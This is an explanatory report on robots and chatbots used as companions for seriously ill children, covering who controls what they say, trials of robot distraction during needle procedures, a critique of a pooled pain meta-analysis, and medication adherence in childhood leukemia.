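# AI companions for seriously ill children: evidence, design and safeguards

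## Seriously ill children and the AI companions they meet

An AI companion is a robot, robotic toy or chatbot built to interact with a child socially, as a friend or helper would. Hospitals use them to distract a child during a blood draw, explain a scan, play games, or keep a child company in a room that friends may not enter. Most of those on the wards are socially assistive robots, which help through talk and play rather than physical work. Robin, a wheeled robot about four feet tall with a cartoon face on a screen, visits patients in American hospitals, clinics and nursing homes. Haru, a tabletop robot about a foot high from Honda's research institute, works with children who have cancer in Seville. Hospitals keep introducing others, including one at the Reina Sofía hospital in Córdoba that Álvarez (2026) reported on in *Doctor Leo, el nuevo robot que acompaña a los niños enfermos*.

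People wrote or typed much of what these robots have said to children, even though the robots are called "AI". We therefore need to know who or what produces a companion's words before asking whether it helps or what it should say about dying.

### Two years of treatment

Acute lymphoblastic leukemia, a cancer of the blood, is the most common cancer in children, and its incidence peaks at around three to five years of age. In developed countries, well over 90% of patients survive it long-term, but treatment lasts roughly two years. Some of the chemotherapy has to be injected into the fluid around the brain and spinal cord through a needle in the lower back, a procedure called a lumbar puncture. According to *Success and complications in lumbar punctures of pediatric patients with leukemia*, a child has from five to more than 20 of these punctures. According to the same trial protocol, bleeding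 during the early punctures can carry leukemia cells into the spinal fluid and worsen the child's prospects, so a smooth procedure matters medically as well as for the child's comfort. Children also have blood draws and intravenous lines.

Treatment also weakens the immune system, so hospitals keep the child away from other people. Justin Wagner, a pediatric surgeon quoted in UCLA Health's *Welcome, Robin the AI robot*, accepts that physical isolation is necessary but not that the child has to feel isolated. Much of the case for AI companions depends on that distinction.

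Serious illness can keep children out of school for months. In a small survey of young patients, *Optimization of School Reintegration for Pediatric Oncology Patients and Their Peers* found that 39% had missed two to six months of school and another 23% had missed six to twelve. Two thirds worried about catching up with classwork, and about half worried that others would treat them differently. *Educational outcomes in childhood cancer survivors* analyzed records for all of Scotland and found that pupils with blood cancers were absent about twice as often as their peers. Some hospitals use telepresence robots, the subject of *Keeping Connected With School*, to help children take part in class. The child speaks to real classmates through the robot, which is not an AI companion because it doesn't generate any conversation itself.

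Children's sleep is also disrupted in hospital. *Impact of an Intervention Aimed at Improving Sleep Quality in Hospitalized Children* found that children slept about nine hours both at home and in hospital, but 79% woke during the night in hospital, compared with 25% at home. Staff enter a hospitalized child's room about ten times a night on average, according to earlier work cited in *Promoting a Sleep-friendly Environment by Minimizing Overnight Room Entries*. These figures are not specific to cancer wards. *The future of paediatric sleep medicine* lists noise, light, pain and anxiety as other causes. A child with cancer may therefore be awake at night with a phone within reach while their parent is asleep.

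### The adults around the bed

Parents and nurses look after the child for most of the day. Psychologists assess how the child is coping and thinking, but they have little time. At the Seville hospital, the neuropsychologists could do only 510 assessments a year, including follow-ups (Honda, 2024).

Child life specialists, called health play specialists in Britain, are the adults whose work is closest to an AI companion's. They are hospital professionals who prepare children for procedures and support them through play. According to *Five Reasons Why Pediatric Settings Should Integrate the Play Specialist*, they usually train after a degree in psychology or education, and they study child development so that they can fit the play to a child's age and diagnosis. Examples in Consultant360 include dolls fitted with central lines (tubes into a large vein), painting with syringes, and unfinished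 sentences such as "The worst thing about the hospital is …". Unfinished sentences invite children to bring up whatever frightens them, so the specialist has to be ready to respond.

Child life and play specialists also work with the child's family. The Association of Child Life Professionals includes informing and guiding parents and siblings in the job, and *Four perspectives for oncological children support* describes play specialists as mediators between families and the medical team. A good specialist will therefore often know what the parents have told the child about the illness, while a robot has this information only if someone provides it.

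Child life programs adopted new devices before the current wave of AI. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *AAP policy details growing child life services* mentions virtual reality for distraction and internet devices for contact with school. In *Perspectives of Child Life Specialists*, researchers brought a small humanoid robot called MEDi into a children's hospital as another tool for the specialists. MEDi is a NAO, a commercial robot used in many of the trials, and is programmed with techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy.

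### Who chooses the words

Companions differ most in who chooses the words the child hears, and when that person chooses them.

In a scripted companion, people write the lines beforehand and software picks among them. Calepso, Behrwind and colleagues (2026), in *Toward automated interactions for pediatric inpatients using a social robot*, put the robot Haru into single rooms on the children's cancer and stem cell transplant unit of the Charité hospital in Berlin. Eight patients aged 5 to 17 talked with it for about 15 minutes each, with no hidden operator. Haru asked for the child's name and age and made small talk ("What's your favorite season?"). The script then branched by age, with a short story for younger children and riddles or science facts for older ones. A speech-recognition model turned the child's words into text, but the replies came from the script. If the software missed an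 expected answer, Haru gave a generic reaction and went on, except at points such as name and age, where it asked again. Network delays disrupted the turn-taking, and the recognizer sometimes wrote numbers as words and sometimes as numerals, which affected the choice of branch. Teenagers found the interaction rather mechanical.

A teleoperated companion is controlled live by a hidden human operator, which robotics researchers call a "Wizard of Oz" set-up. In one study in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), a Pepper or Sanbot robot greeted a child before a medical procedure, chatted about likes and dislikes, danced and played guessing games until the sedation took hold. An operator supplied the robot's words through a speech synthesizer. In *Towards Using Social HRI for Improving Children's Healthcare Experiences*, Foster and Petrick (2020) observed that the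 robots tried until then for painful procedures had tended to be teleoperated, which they said limited the robots' flexibility and robustness.

Hybrid systems divide the work between a person and a program in different ways. *Emotional Distraction for Children Anxiety Reduction During Vaccination* (2019) describes a NAO robot programmed with separate blocks of behavior: an introduction, a chat about music and films, and a game of blowing on a pinwheel. An operator started each block to match the steps of the vaccination, so the person controlled the timing while the program supplied the words. With Robin, a person and software both supply the words.

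A generative companion uses a large language model to produce new replies, so no one approves each sentence beforehand. Hospital examples are scarce. *Toward Personalized Social Robots for Child Well-being* (Huang, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) tabulates nine representative studies of robots that assess or talk with patients, and only one used a language model. That study had a Furhat robot running OpenAI's GPT-4o talk with 21 people who had osteoarthritis, which is not a childhood disease. More are in development, including Codey, a humanoid just under a meter tall from the Seattle company Mind Children. Codey converses without a remote operator, according to InternetUA's *У США створили автономного робота Codey для шкіл та лікарень* (2026). The company wants to place it in health care and education, but planned its first pilots for museums and hotels.

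### Haru in Seville

The Virgen del Rocío University Hospital in Seville began trials of Honda's robot Haru on its children's cancer ward in 2021. In November 2024 it moved to regular use with ten units, which are to stay in service until 2027, according to Hope's *Honda Robot Helps Young Cancer Patients Undergoing Long-Term Treatment* (2024). Haru helps the neuropsychologists with assessments, guides children through rehabilitation exercises, keeps them company in playrooms and bedrooms, and links them by video to their classrooms. Honda expects Haru's help to raise the number of assessments from 510 a year to as many as 4,500. Huang and colleagues cite more recent work in which Haru gave a standard anxiety questionnaire to 81 children in the hospital's care, in one session each.

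Honda calls its robot Haru "AI-powered". In Honda's description, the AI mainly estimates the child's state from facial expression and tone of voice, which cameras and microphones pick up. People can still prepare the robot's replies in advance. *Developing Autonomous Robot-Mediated Behavior Coaching Sessions with Haru* (2024) describes such a system, already tried in hospital dialogues, in which developers load a prepared dialogue into a behavior tree, a branching plan of what the robot does next.

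### Robin, and who is speaking through it

Robin has been controlled in several ways over time. At UCLA Mattel Children's Hospital, between October 2020 and April 2021, it was entirely teleoperated. UCLA Health's *A visit from a social robot improves hospitalized children’s outlook* describes how child life specialists held hour-long visits through Robin, which researchers compared with visits by ordinary tablet.

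Golden (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Hospitals are leaning on an AI-powered therapy robot*, that by September 2025 Robin was in 30 health care facilities in California, Massachusetts, New York and Indiana. The robot was about 30% autonomous, and a team of remote operators controlled the rest while clinical staff looked on. Golden does not say whether the 30% is a share of minutes, sentences, kinds of task or something else, and these would mean quite different things for a child in conversation.

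Wessling (2026), in *How Robin, the robotic companion, keeps patients calm during hospital visits*, reports that in August 2026 Robin was still at around 30 sites, including hospitals, dental clinics and adult care homes. Its maker, Expper Technologies, had about ten more deployments planned. Davit Martirosyan, the company's co-founder and head of engineering, now said that the AI could handle everything in most situations and that operators stepped in when something fell outside its scope. If that is right, the balance between software and operators reversed in less than a year. But the company gives no figure, and its description may reflect what the software can do more than what it does in practice. Neither Golden nor Wessling says whether the software recites stored lines or composes new ones. Some lines appear to be stored, since Expper tried "dog" and "cat" as Robin's favorite animal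 before settling on "chicken", which made the children laugh.

Hospital staff decide whom Robin sees. At a children's hospital in Orange County, Golden watched an employee read out a list of patients and the time to spend with each. UMass Memorial Health's *Helping Children Heal, Robin the Robot Enhances Care for Pediatric Patients* reports that doctors, nurses and child life specialists agree on priorities, and most often send Robin to children who have been in the hospital for a while or are in isolation. Robin is available there only from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., which protects sleep, meals and family visits. The child life manager contacts Expper several times a month to suggest content; when she asked for Hanukkah songs and images, the company added them. Staff can also pass on small details about a patient, such as a favorite film. A child life specialist stays in the room at important moments.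 Before one boy with leukemia had an intravenous line put in, a specialist showed him the equipment, and Robin then played a cartoon of itself having the same thing done.

This arrangement makes the best stories about Robin hard to interpret. The same boy, Luca, met Robin in a corridor days after his diagnosis, and it greeted him by name and said it had been a while. His mother was moved that "she remembered him". At UMass Memorial, a boy who could not speak typed answers on a tablet, and Robin read them through its camera and told him not to rush. Either the software or a remote operator could have produced these responses. The stories are good evidence that children enjoy Robin, but we can learn almost nothing from them about what its AI can do alone.

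### Why control matters more than shape

Suppose a six-year-old, halfway through a riddle, says that the boy in the next room died last night. A script like the Berlin one has no branch for this. It would probably produce a generic reaction and go on to the next riddle. That would be a dreadful reply, but the team can find the problem beforehand by reading the script. A human operator can stop the game and fetch a nurse. How well that goes depends on the operator. A child life specialist has trained for such moments, whereas a company employee in another city may know little about the child beyond a favorite film. A language model would very likely talk about the death, fluently and in a kind voice, but no one would have read its answer first. Instructing the model to avoid certain topics helps, but Calepso and colleagues warn that it offers no guarantee, which is partly why they began with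 a script.

The same robot body can be controlled in any of these ways. NAO has been used both as a pre-programmed robot and under an operator's control. Robin was fully controlled by a person in 2020, and it is still about four feet tall, but software now does much more of the talking. A hospital that approved Robin because of the UCLA visits would have approved a specialist's judgment delivered through a robot. Some hazards do depend on the body, though the precautions against them don't affect what a child hears. Robin has to stay clean enough for isolation rooms, an Expper operator watches while it moves through hallways, and it stops if it loses its connection.

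The same test separates hospital devices from the AI products a family brings in. A consumer AI toy may look much like a ward robot, and a general chatbot such as ChatGPT has no body, but no one on the ward chose either of them, limits their hours or knows what they are saying. Both are also available at three in the morning, when Robin is not. Futurism's *Little Helper* set Robin's role as a comforter beside reports of people, especially children, who fell into delusions or mental crises after growing close to chatbots. It then pointed out that Robin is only about 30% autonomous, though this becomes less reassuring as the percentage rises.

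### Which trials came before language models

When a trial reports that a robot calmed children, the robot's words usually came from a person, who either wrote them in advance or was listening at the time. The Pepper and Sanbot study, the vaccination study, the work with MEDi and the UCLA visits all took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, as did a 2021 trial of NAO during blood draws, with 158 participants, that Huang and colleagues list. Seville's trials with Haru began before that date and continued after it. The Berlin study is recent, but its replies were scripted. Huang and colleagues, writing in July 2026, still describe hospital robots as typically rule-based or scripted, with language models introduced only recently.

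## Distraction during painful procedures

Many of the early trials used the robot mainly to hold a child's attention while someone put in a needle. Distraction means drawing a child's attention away from a painful or frightening procedure with something else to watch, hear or do. Parents do it with a song or a phone. *Effect of Distraction Intervention for Needle-Related Pain and Distress in Children* lists trials of music through headphones, a Disney film and guided imagery. A robot is a newer and far more expensive way to do the same thing.

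The usual explanation for why distraction reduces pain is that attention is limited. A needle triggers the same nerve signals whatever the child is looking at, but those signals compete with everything else for attention, and pain hurts less when the child attends to it less. Pan, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of socially assistive robots in improving children's pain*, describe this as competition between stimuli. If they are right, a riddle should work better than a cartoon, because the child has to do something with it. Distraction should also fail as pain gets worse, because strong pain takes up the child's attention, and Pan and colleagues cite earlier work to that effect. A robot might therefore be enough for a needle through numbed skin but inadequate for a lumbar puncture in a child who is awake.

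Preparation, unlike distraction, draws a child's attention to the procedure so that it won't surprise them. For example, a child life specialist might show a boy the tube before it goes into his arm. Coaching gives the child a way to cope during the procedure, most often slow, deep breathing. Robots in the trials often combined these methods, which makes it hard to tell what helped.

The methods can also interfere with each other. Suppose a girl has had thirty needles into her port, a small chamber under the skin that connects to a large vein, and copes by watching the needle and counting to three. A robot that dances until she looks up stops her from doing this. Or suppose a four-year-old boy is so absorbed in the robot's song that the needle surprises him. He may have hurt less today, but he has learned that somebody sticks something into him when the robot sings. Distraction could still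 suit both children on another day, but someone who knows them has to choose it, and has to tell the boy about the needle before the song starts.

### How researchers measure pain, fear and distress

Only the child feels the pain, so researchers ask the child to rate it. The two most common scales, the Faces Pain Scale-Revised and the Wong-Baker FACES scale, each show six faces, scored from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The Wong-Baker faces range from smiling to crying, so a child who enjoyed the robot may pick a happier face that reflects their mood more than their pain. The Faces Pain Scale-Revised leaves out smiles and tears to avoid this. The Children's Fear Scale similarly uses faces to measure fear.

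Distress is behavior other people can see, such as crying, pulling away or having to be held down. Observers score it at the bedside or later from video. Some scales treat such behavior as a sign of pain. FLACC, for instance, gives up to two points each for face, legs, activity, cry and consolability. A robot that stops a child from crying will therefore lower the child's FLACC score even if the needle hurts just as much.

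Children's and observers' pain ratings can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. A child may be in pain but lie still watching the robot, while another may scream from fear before the needle touches her. Young children also find it hard to grade a feeling on a scale, and some will give the answer they think an adult wants. Observers' ratings may be biased too, because observers can usually see or hear the robot. Pan and colleagues point out that even raters who don't know a study's purpose may work out from the video which group each child was in.

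When children are asked about their pain matters too. In *Socially-Assistive Robots Using Empathy to Reduce Pain and Distress*, Trost, Chrysilla and colleagues (2020) asked children to rate their pain at the start, just before an intravenous line went in, and afterwards, but not during the insertion, which presumably hurt most. Video raters did score the insertion, and their scores rose sharply at that point, while the children's own ratings showed no significant change over time.

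### What the needle trials compared

*Study protocol for a randomised controlled trial of humanoid robot-based distraction*, by Ali, Sivakumar and colleagues, describes the simplest comparison, a robot against usual care. The trial included 86 children aged 6 to 11 who needed an intravenous line in a Canadian emergency department. For half of them, a NAO robot introduced itself, guided their breathing and danced during the insertion. Most children in both groups had numbing cream. According to IVTeam's *humanoid robot based distraction therapy during iv cannulation*, median pain was 2 with the robot and 4 without it, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.13). Observed distress was modestly lower with the robot. Parents in the robot group were less anxious afterwards, and 95% were very satisfied with the pain management, against 72% in the other group.

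The trial is weak evidence that robots reduce distress, and it leaves open whether they reduce pain. The distress result only just passed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and everyone in the room knew which children had the robot. A one-face difference in pain scores would matter to a child, but a trial of 86 was too small to confirm or exclude it.

*Effectiveness of MEDi® for the Management of Children's Pain and Fear* (Lee, Pearson and colleagues, 2019) tested coaching more than distraction. The MEDi robot spent about ten minutes before surgery greeting each child by name, teaching deep breathing and giving encouragement. The study recruited 137 children aged 4 to 12, and the full results, which Lee-Krueger and others published in 2021, cover 103. *Effectiveness of Social Robots in Relieving Children's and Adolescents' Anxiety, Pain, Fear* (Kauppinen, Forsman and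 colleagues, 2026) tabulates the pain ratings. The children rated their pain at 2.74 with the robot and 2.76 without it. Parents, research assistants and anesthesiologists all rated pain slightly higher in the robot group, but the differences were negligible. Self-report and observation therefore both indicate that the robot made no difference to pain. All the children had numbing gel as part of standard care, so there may have been little pain left to relieve.

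The trial with participants most like the children in this report is *Using the MEDiPORT humanoid robot to reduce procedural pain and distress* (Jibb, Birnie and colleagues, 2018). It included 40 children aged 4 to 9 who had cancer and needed a needle in their port. The team chose this procedure because children often call it painful and frightening even with anesthetic cream (Ouellette, Stinson and colleagues, 2017, *Using a humanoid robot to reduce procedural pain in children with cancer*). While a nurse inserted the needle, the robot either coached the child with cognitive-behavioral techniques such as deep breathing, or danced and sang. Pain did not differ between the groups, but distress was lower with the dancing robot.

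A dancing robot is an active comparator, meaning that the comparison group also gets something that might work. This design is well suited to the narrow question of whether it matters what the robot does, because both groups had a novel machine in the room and the same fuss around it. If the two groups have equal results, however, both robots may have relieved pain or neither may have, and it is impossible to tell which without a group that had no robot.

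The distress result was surprising because coaching was the treatment the team had designed. A frightened five-year-old may find it hard to follow instructions. The coaching robot also broke down more often, which could also explain the result, since losing the connection halfway through a breathing exercise would disrupt the coaching.

Trost and colleagues randomized children who needed an intravenous line before an MRI scan to an "empathic" robot, a distracting robot or no robot, and analyzed 31 of them. A child life specialist helped in all three groups. The empathic robot asked about the child's pain and fear, responded to the answers the child chose on a tablet, and helped with preparation and breathing. The distracting robot played a dress-up game. Both were the same small machine following a script. According to the published article, a study member operated the robot. Trost's (2019)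 master's thesis on the same trial, *Socially-assistive robots using empathy to reduce pain during peripheral IV placement*, describes it as working autonomously with someone present to fix problems.

The groups did not differ significantly in pain (p = 0.758) or fear. On average, final pain scores were lowest with the empathic robot and highest with the distracting robot, with the no-robot group in between. Jibb's trial found the reverse pattern, with plain entertainment doing better. The length of the procedure might explain the difference. Placing the line took 30 minutes on average, compared with seven to ten minutes for the sessions in Jibb's trial, and Trost suggests that distraction alone may not last that long. The difference might also be due to chance, because Trost had calculated that the trial needed 66 children and got about half. The groups also had very different histories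 with needles. None of the children in the empathic group had been through more than 15 intravenous lines, compared with 40% of the distraction group and 60% of the group without a robot.

When asked whether having the robot there made the needle hurt less, children rated the empathic robot 7.45 out of 8 and the distracting robot 4.88. Their pain ratings did not support this difference. Children can like a robot and believe it helped while feeling about as much pain as other children, so satisfaction scores can't replace pain scores.

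### The pooled estimate and the trial that dominates it

*Socially Assistive Robots for Pain Management and Emotional Responses* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews 13 randomized trials published between 2013 and 2023, with 619 children and teenagers in six countries. Each trial had between 11 and 103 participants. The robots ran on prepared programs, live human control or a mixture of the two, except for a robotic seal that reacts to stroking and a toy that follows people around. None of the trials tested a language model. Seven trials reported enough data for a meta-analysis, which averages results across trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

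For pain, Hsu and colleagues combined five trials and found a difference of −0.89 points in favor of robots (95% confidence interval −1.32 to −0.47). They found no significant effect on anxiety (−1.00, −2.44 to 1.44), fear (−0.04, −1.72 to 1.64) or distress (−0.23, −6.00 to 5.54). They rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate and concluded that robots show "consistent and reproducible benefits" for pain in similar hospital settings.

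Even if the pooled result is correct, the benefit is small. The faces on the scale are two points apart, so 0.89 points is less than half the distance between two neighbouring faces. The conclusion also fits poorly with the individual trials. Six of the 13 measured pain, and only one of the six found a significant reduction. The six include a trial of a remote-controlled teddy bear that was not in the pooled analysis.

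Trost's trial accounts for most of this. The table below uses the means, standard deviations and group sizes that Hsu and colleagues reported. The differences and weights were recalculated for this report, and Trost's trial has 84% of the weight, compared with 85.1% in the review.

| Trial | Children (robot / comparison) | Pain with robot, mean (SD) | Pain in comparison group, mean (SD) | Difference | Weight |
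|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 43 / 43 | 2.71 (2.96) | 3.74 (3.08) | −1.03 | 5% |
| Jibb and colleagues | 19 / 21 | 1.00 (2.30) | 1.40 (3.00) | −0.40 | 3% |
| Lee-Krueger | 45 / 58 | 2.74 (2.96) | 2.76 (2.97) | −0.02 | 6% |
| Okita | 9 / 9 | 2.78 (1.92) | 5.13 (2.30) | −2.35 | 2% |
| Trost and colleagues | 11 / 10 | 1.55 (0.30) | 2.47 (0.40) | −0.92 | 84% |

A trial's weight is one divided by the variance of its result. That variance is the sum, over the two groups, of the squared standard deviation divided by the number of children. It is 0.42 for Ali's trial and 0.024 for Trost's. Trost's trial, with 21 children in the table, therefore counts about seventeen times as much as Ali's, with 86, only because its standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.40, while those of the other trials are mostly between 2 and 3.

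The standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.40 are hard to believe. They would mean that nearly every child in a group gave almost the same answer, on a scale whose faces are two points apart. For fear in the same trial, the review reports larger standard deviations, 1.33 and 0.76, even though the fear scale is much shorter. If 0.30 and 0.40 were right, the difference between the groups would also be almost six times its standard error, which is highly significant, yet Trost and colleagues found no significant difference.

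They are most likely standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of an average and are smaller than standard deviations, here by a factor of a little over three. The original article can't be used to check this, because Trost and colleagues showed the pain scores only in a graph and printed neither number. A year before Hsu and colleagues, Pan and colleagues extracted the averages from the graph but not the standard deviations. They wrote to Trost and colleagues, got no usable reply, and left the trial out of their calculation. Hsu and colleagues also say they contacted authors for missing data, so they may have received figures that Pan's team did not, but they don't say where the figures they used for this trial came from.

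Without Trost's trial, the same recalculation gives a pooled difference of −0.71, with an interval from −1.41 to 0.00. Hsu and colleagues used the Hartung-Knapp adjustment, a stricter method meant for small numbers of trials, which widens the interval to −2.11 to 0.69. Keeping the trial but treating its figures as standard errors gives −0.78, with an interval from −1.35 to −0.21 by the ordinary method, which still favors robots, and from −1.65 to 0.09 by the stricter one. The average barely changes, but it becomes less certain. Robots may slightly reduce pain during a procedure, but on these data they may also have no effect.

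Hsu and colleagues warn that this one trial may have a disproportionate influence on the result. Their prediction interval, the range in which a future trial's true effect should fall, doesn't settle that concern, although they find it reassuring because it also lies wholly below zero. The interval depends on the same two standard deviations, and at −1.29 to −0.49 it is narrower than the confidence interval, even though a future trial should be harder to predict than an average.

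Correcting the numbers would not solve another problem with the pooled average, which is that both groups had a robot in two of the five trials. Jibb's trial compared coaching with dancing. In Okita's, girls in hospital spent half an hour with the robotic seal, either with their mothers or alone. Okita's is the only one of the five with a significant effect on pain, but that effect came from the mother's presence, so the trial doesn't belong in an average for robots. Without those two trials and Trost's, only Ali's and Lee-Krueger's remain, and their pooled effect is −0.47, with an interval from −1.33 to 0.38. Lee-Krueger's trial used the robot before the needle. Ali's is therefore the only trial in the pool that tested whether distracting a child with a robot during a needle reduces pain more than usual care does, and its result was inconclusive.

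### Why another review found the opposite

Pan and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from ten trials with 815 children, all of needle procedures or dental treatment. They found no effect on pain (−0.02, from −0.81 to 0.78), but less anxiety (−0.36) and less distress (−0.67). These are standardized differences, which express the gap in standard deviations so that results from different scales can be averaged. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. Pan and colleagues rated all of this evidence as low-certainty.

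The choice of trials accounts for much of the disagreement over pain. Pan's pooled analysis left out Trost's trial. It also left out Ali's, because the scores were too skewed. It included trials from outside hospital wards, including the first robot trial of this kind, in which 57 children, most of them healthy, had a flu vaccination with or without help from a NAO robot. That trial found less pain and distress with the robot, but not enough to shift the average when combined with four others.

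The reviews measured different things when they assessed anxiety and distress. Hsu and colleagues prioritised children's own reports, reasoning that anxiety is a private experience, while Pan's distress figure comes entirely from observers. None of the three trials behind Hsu's anxiety figure involved a needle. In one, a psychologist treated children with cancer over eight sessions, with or without a robot. Okita's trial used the seal. In the third, a toy robot encouraged children to get up and walk after surgery. Because nobody in these trials was waiting for a procedure, Hsu's anxiety result is not evidence that robots fail to calm children beforehand.

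The distress figure is even less informative. It comes from two trials, Ali's and Jibb's, which used different scales. With only two trials, the stricter method multiplies the standard error by about 12.7 instead of the usual 2. The resulting interval is more than eleven points wide, though Jibb's scale only runs from 1 to 5.

Pan's finding therefore seems the better guide here, although the observers knew who had the robot. It also fits a Dutch blood-draw trial that Pan and colleagues discuss, in which observers scored children with a robot lower before the procedure but not during or after it. A robot may help most while children wait. That would still be worthwhile for a child who dreads every clinic visit, but hospitals should not present it to parents as pain relief.

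### Around an operation

Kauppinen and colleagues reviewed seven studies, with 663 children in total, of robots used before, during and after operations. They found signs that the robots reduced anxiety, but little or no effect on pain, fear or stress. Only one of the studies, Lee-Krueger's trial, measured pain.

The pooled anxiety result comes from two Turkish trials with 302 children having dental treatment, not surgery in the ordinary sense. Before treatment, the difference in anxiety was small and uncertain. Afterwards, children who had a robot chose a calmer face, by an average of half a step on a five-face scale (−0.51, from −0.78 to −0.23), and their pulse was about eight beats a minute slower. Pulse is useful evidence because children can't adjust it to please anyone. However, one trial found no difference in a salivary enzyme that rises with stress, and the other trial's report does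 not describe how the children were randomized.

The remaining studies are weaker. Kauppinen and colleagues count the Pepper and Sanbot study among those that reduced anxiety, but every child in it had a robot, and the study compared earlier ratings with later ones. A sedative was taking effect between those ratings, and sedation usually makes children calmer.

In an Italian study of 60 children, a NAO robot went with one group to the operating area, explained the anesthetic, and pretended to blow into a mask like theirs. Median anxiety during premedication was much lower with the robot (6) than without it (12). However, staff allocated children by day of the week, and Hsu and colleagues marked the study down because the people scoring anxiety had also taken part in the intervention. If the effect is real, it may be due as much to preparation as to distraction, since the robot showed the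 children what would happen to them.

The toy that walked with children after day surgery costs between $27 and $78, while a NAO robot costs $7,500 to $13,000. In a trial of 84 children, those who had the toy rated their anxiety at 2.74, compared with 4.50 for those who walked with only a parent and a nurse. No one has shown that a conversational robot would have reduced their anxiety more, which is a reason to be cautious about expensive machines.

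### Pain that goes on after the procedure

Pain after an operation lasts for days, much longer than pain from a needle. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried a robot with 37 children in Taiwan who had just had their tonsils or adenoids removed (*Effectiveness of Socially Assistive Robots in Promoting Positive Emotional Responses*). In a session of about 17 minutes, the robot chatted with the child, stayed silent during a video about recovering at home, then asked questions about the video and talked about whatever the child brought up. A hidden operator controlled its speech and expressions throughout.

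Median pain fell from 6 to 4 by the children's own rating and from 3 to 1 by an observer's. The researchers timed the sessions between doses of acetaminophen so that a fresh dose would not explain the change. But they had no comparison group, and 15 minutes of company and a video might have reduced pain as much. The children's own ratings may also have been biased, because the robot they had just befriended guided them through the pain scale.

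Although the children rated their pain lower, software that reads facial expressions scored them as unhappy throughout. On a scale from −1 to +1, their expressions averaged −0.14 during the opening chat, −0.24 during the video and −0.15 during the final conversation, with no statistically significant differences between phases. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a sore throat can cause an expression that the software mistakes for sadness. Even so, the readings suggest that a child whose pain score has dropped may not be having a good time.

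### The twentieth needle

In 11 of the 13 trials that Hsu and colleagues reviewed in 2025, the child met the robot only once, but a child with leukemia faces needles for two years. Novelty is part of what makes a robot distracting, and a single session can't show how much of the effect remains after the child has heard all the songs. The effect could also grow if the robot becomes a familiar part of a routine.

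How a child remembers a needle procedure may matter more than how she rated it at the time, because she brings that memory to the next one. Rheel, Vervoort and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Effect of Robot-Led Distraction during Needle Procedures on Pain-Related Memory Bias*, a pilot with 22 chronically ill children in which a robot ran a quiz during the procedure. Kauppinen and colleagues cite it as a case where pain was lower with the robot, but a sample this small can show little more than that such a study is feasible. More evidence about the needle procedure itself may come from a larger, randomized trial of an "AI-enhanced" robot for intravenous insertion, which a team that includes Ali has completed, according to the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP).

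The beam in radiotherapy doesn't hurt, but a course can mean daily sessions for weeks, so a distraction has to keep working through many repetitions. Each time, the child has to lie still while parents and staff leave the room to avoid the radiation, and young children often need a general anesthetic to get through it. The cancer institute in Montpellier has brought in Miroki, a robot from the French company Enchanted Tools, to keep children company during treatment. None of the trials in Hsu's or Kauppinen's review took place in radiotherapy. A pain score would be the wrong test of such a robot, and a trial should instead measure how many children manage without the anesthetic and whether they still do in the fifth week.

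## Adherence to treatment and the limits of persuasion

Adherence is how closely a patient follows the agreed treatment. The needle trials mostly studied something different, cooperation during a single procedure. A dancing robot may help a child hold still, but a nurse is there to complete the procedure either way. Adherence mostly happens at home, where a child may have to take a tablet every evening for two years without hospital staff present.

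Researchers judge adherence by what patients do, because knowledge and good intentions are poor substitutes. A girl can answer every question about insulin correctly and still skip the injection, or sincerely promise a robot that she will take her tablets and then forget. The motivation that participants reported in a chatbot study in Okayama is therefore not a measure of adherence.

### Why a few missed tablets matter

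In the final phase of treatment for acute lymphoblastic leukemia, which lasts 18 to 24 months, children take the chemotherapy drug mercaptopurine by mouth every day. Bhatia, Hageman and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence-enhancing intervention and relapse in childhood acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, followed 444 patients in this phase. Of those who took less than 95% of their doses, 13.4% relapsed within five years, compared with 6.0% of the others. A child falls below 95% by missing more than three tablets in two months. An earlier study by the same group found a relapse risk 2.7 times as high below that threshold, and *Adherence to Oral Chemotherapy in Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia during Maintenance Therapy* cites estimates of up to 3.9 times.

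These comparisons don't prove that the missed tablets caused the relapses, since families who miss doses may differ in other ways. But relapse is also more common in children with low levels of the drug in their bodies, so it would be unwise to assume that the tablets don't matter.

It is hard to count the doses a child takes. Bhatia and colleagues used a bottle whose cap records each opening, but a child can open a bottle without swallowing anything. Blood tests for the drug's breakdown products are a closer measure of what was swallowed, but the results also depend on the dose and on how each child's body processes the drug. Asking patients is the least reliable method, because those who miss doses are also more likely to overstate how many they took, according to earlier work cited in *Digital health interventions for medication adherence and adherence-related outcomes in pediatric oncology*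 (Albargi, Alahmadi and colleagues, 2026).

Forgetting is the most common reason for a missed dose, and a machine ought to be able to help with that. In the trial that Bhatia and colleagues followed up, every family watched an educational video. Half also got daily text messages and had a parent watch the child take the tablet. *Effect of a Daily Text Messaging and Directly Supervised Therapy Intervention* reported in 2020 that these additions made no clear difference overall. In the group that received them, 65% of patients reached 95% adherence, against 59% in the other group (p = 0.08). They seemed to help patients aged 12 or over who had been missing more than a tenth of their doses, whose average adherence was 83.4% with the additions and 74.6% without.

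Fewer of the older patients in the reminder group relapsed within five years (10.5% against 15.1%), but chance could easily explain the difference. The difference was larger among older patients whose leukemia had responded well to initial treatment, with two relapses among 60 patients against eight among 61. However, the researchers chose that subgroup afterwards, and ten relapses are very few to base a conclusion on.

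The trial's reminders could do little to improve adherence among younger children. Before the reminders began, the median child under 12 was already taking 97% to 100% of the tablets, presumably because a parent gave them the medicine. This weakens the case for using a robot to improve adherence, because the children most likely to enjoy it have parents who already manage the medicine, while the teenagers who miss doses may well find it babyish.

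### Re-Mission, a game about taking medicine

The best evidence that something playful can change whether young cancer patients take their medicine comes from a trial of a video game. *A Video Game Improves Behavioral Outcomes in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Kato, Cole and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomized trial of 375 patients aged 13 to 29 at 34 medical centers. Everyone received a small computer with an Indiana Jones game on it. About half also got Re-Mission, in which the player steers a tiny robot through a patient's body and uses chemotherapy and antibiotics as ammunition. Nobody dies in the game, and if the player fails, the robot powers down and the mission starts again.

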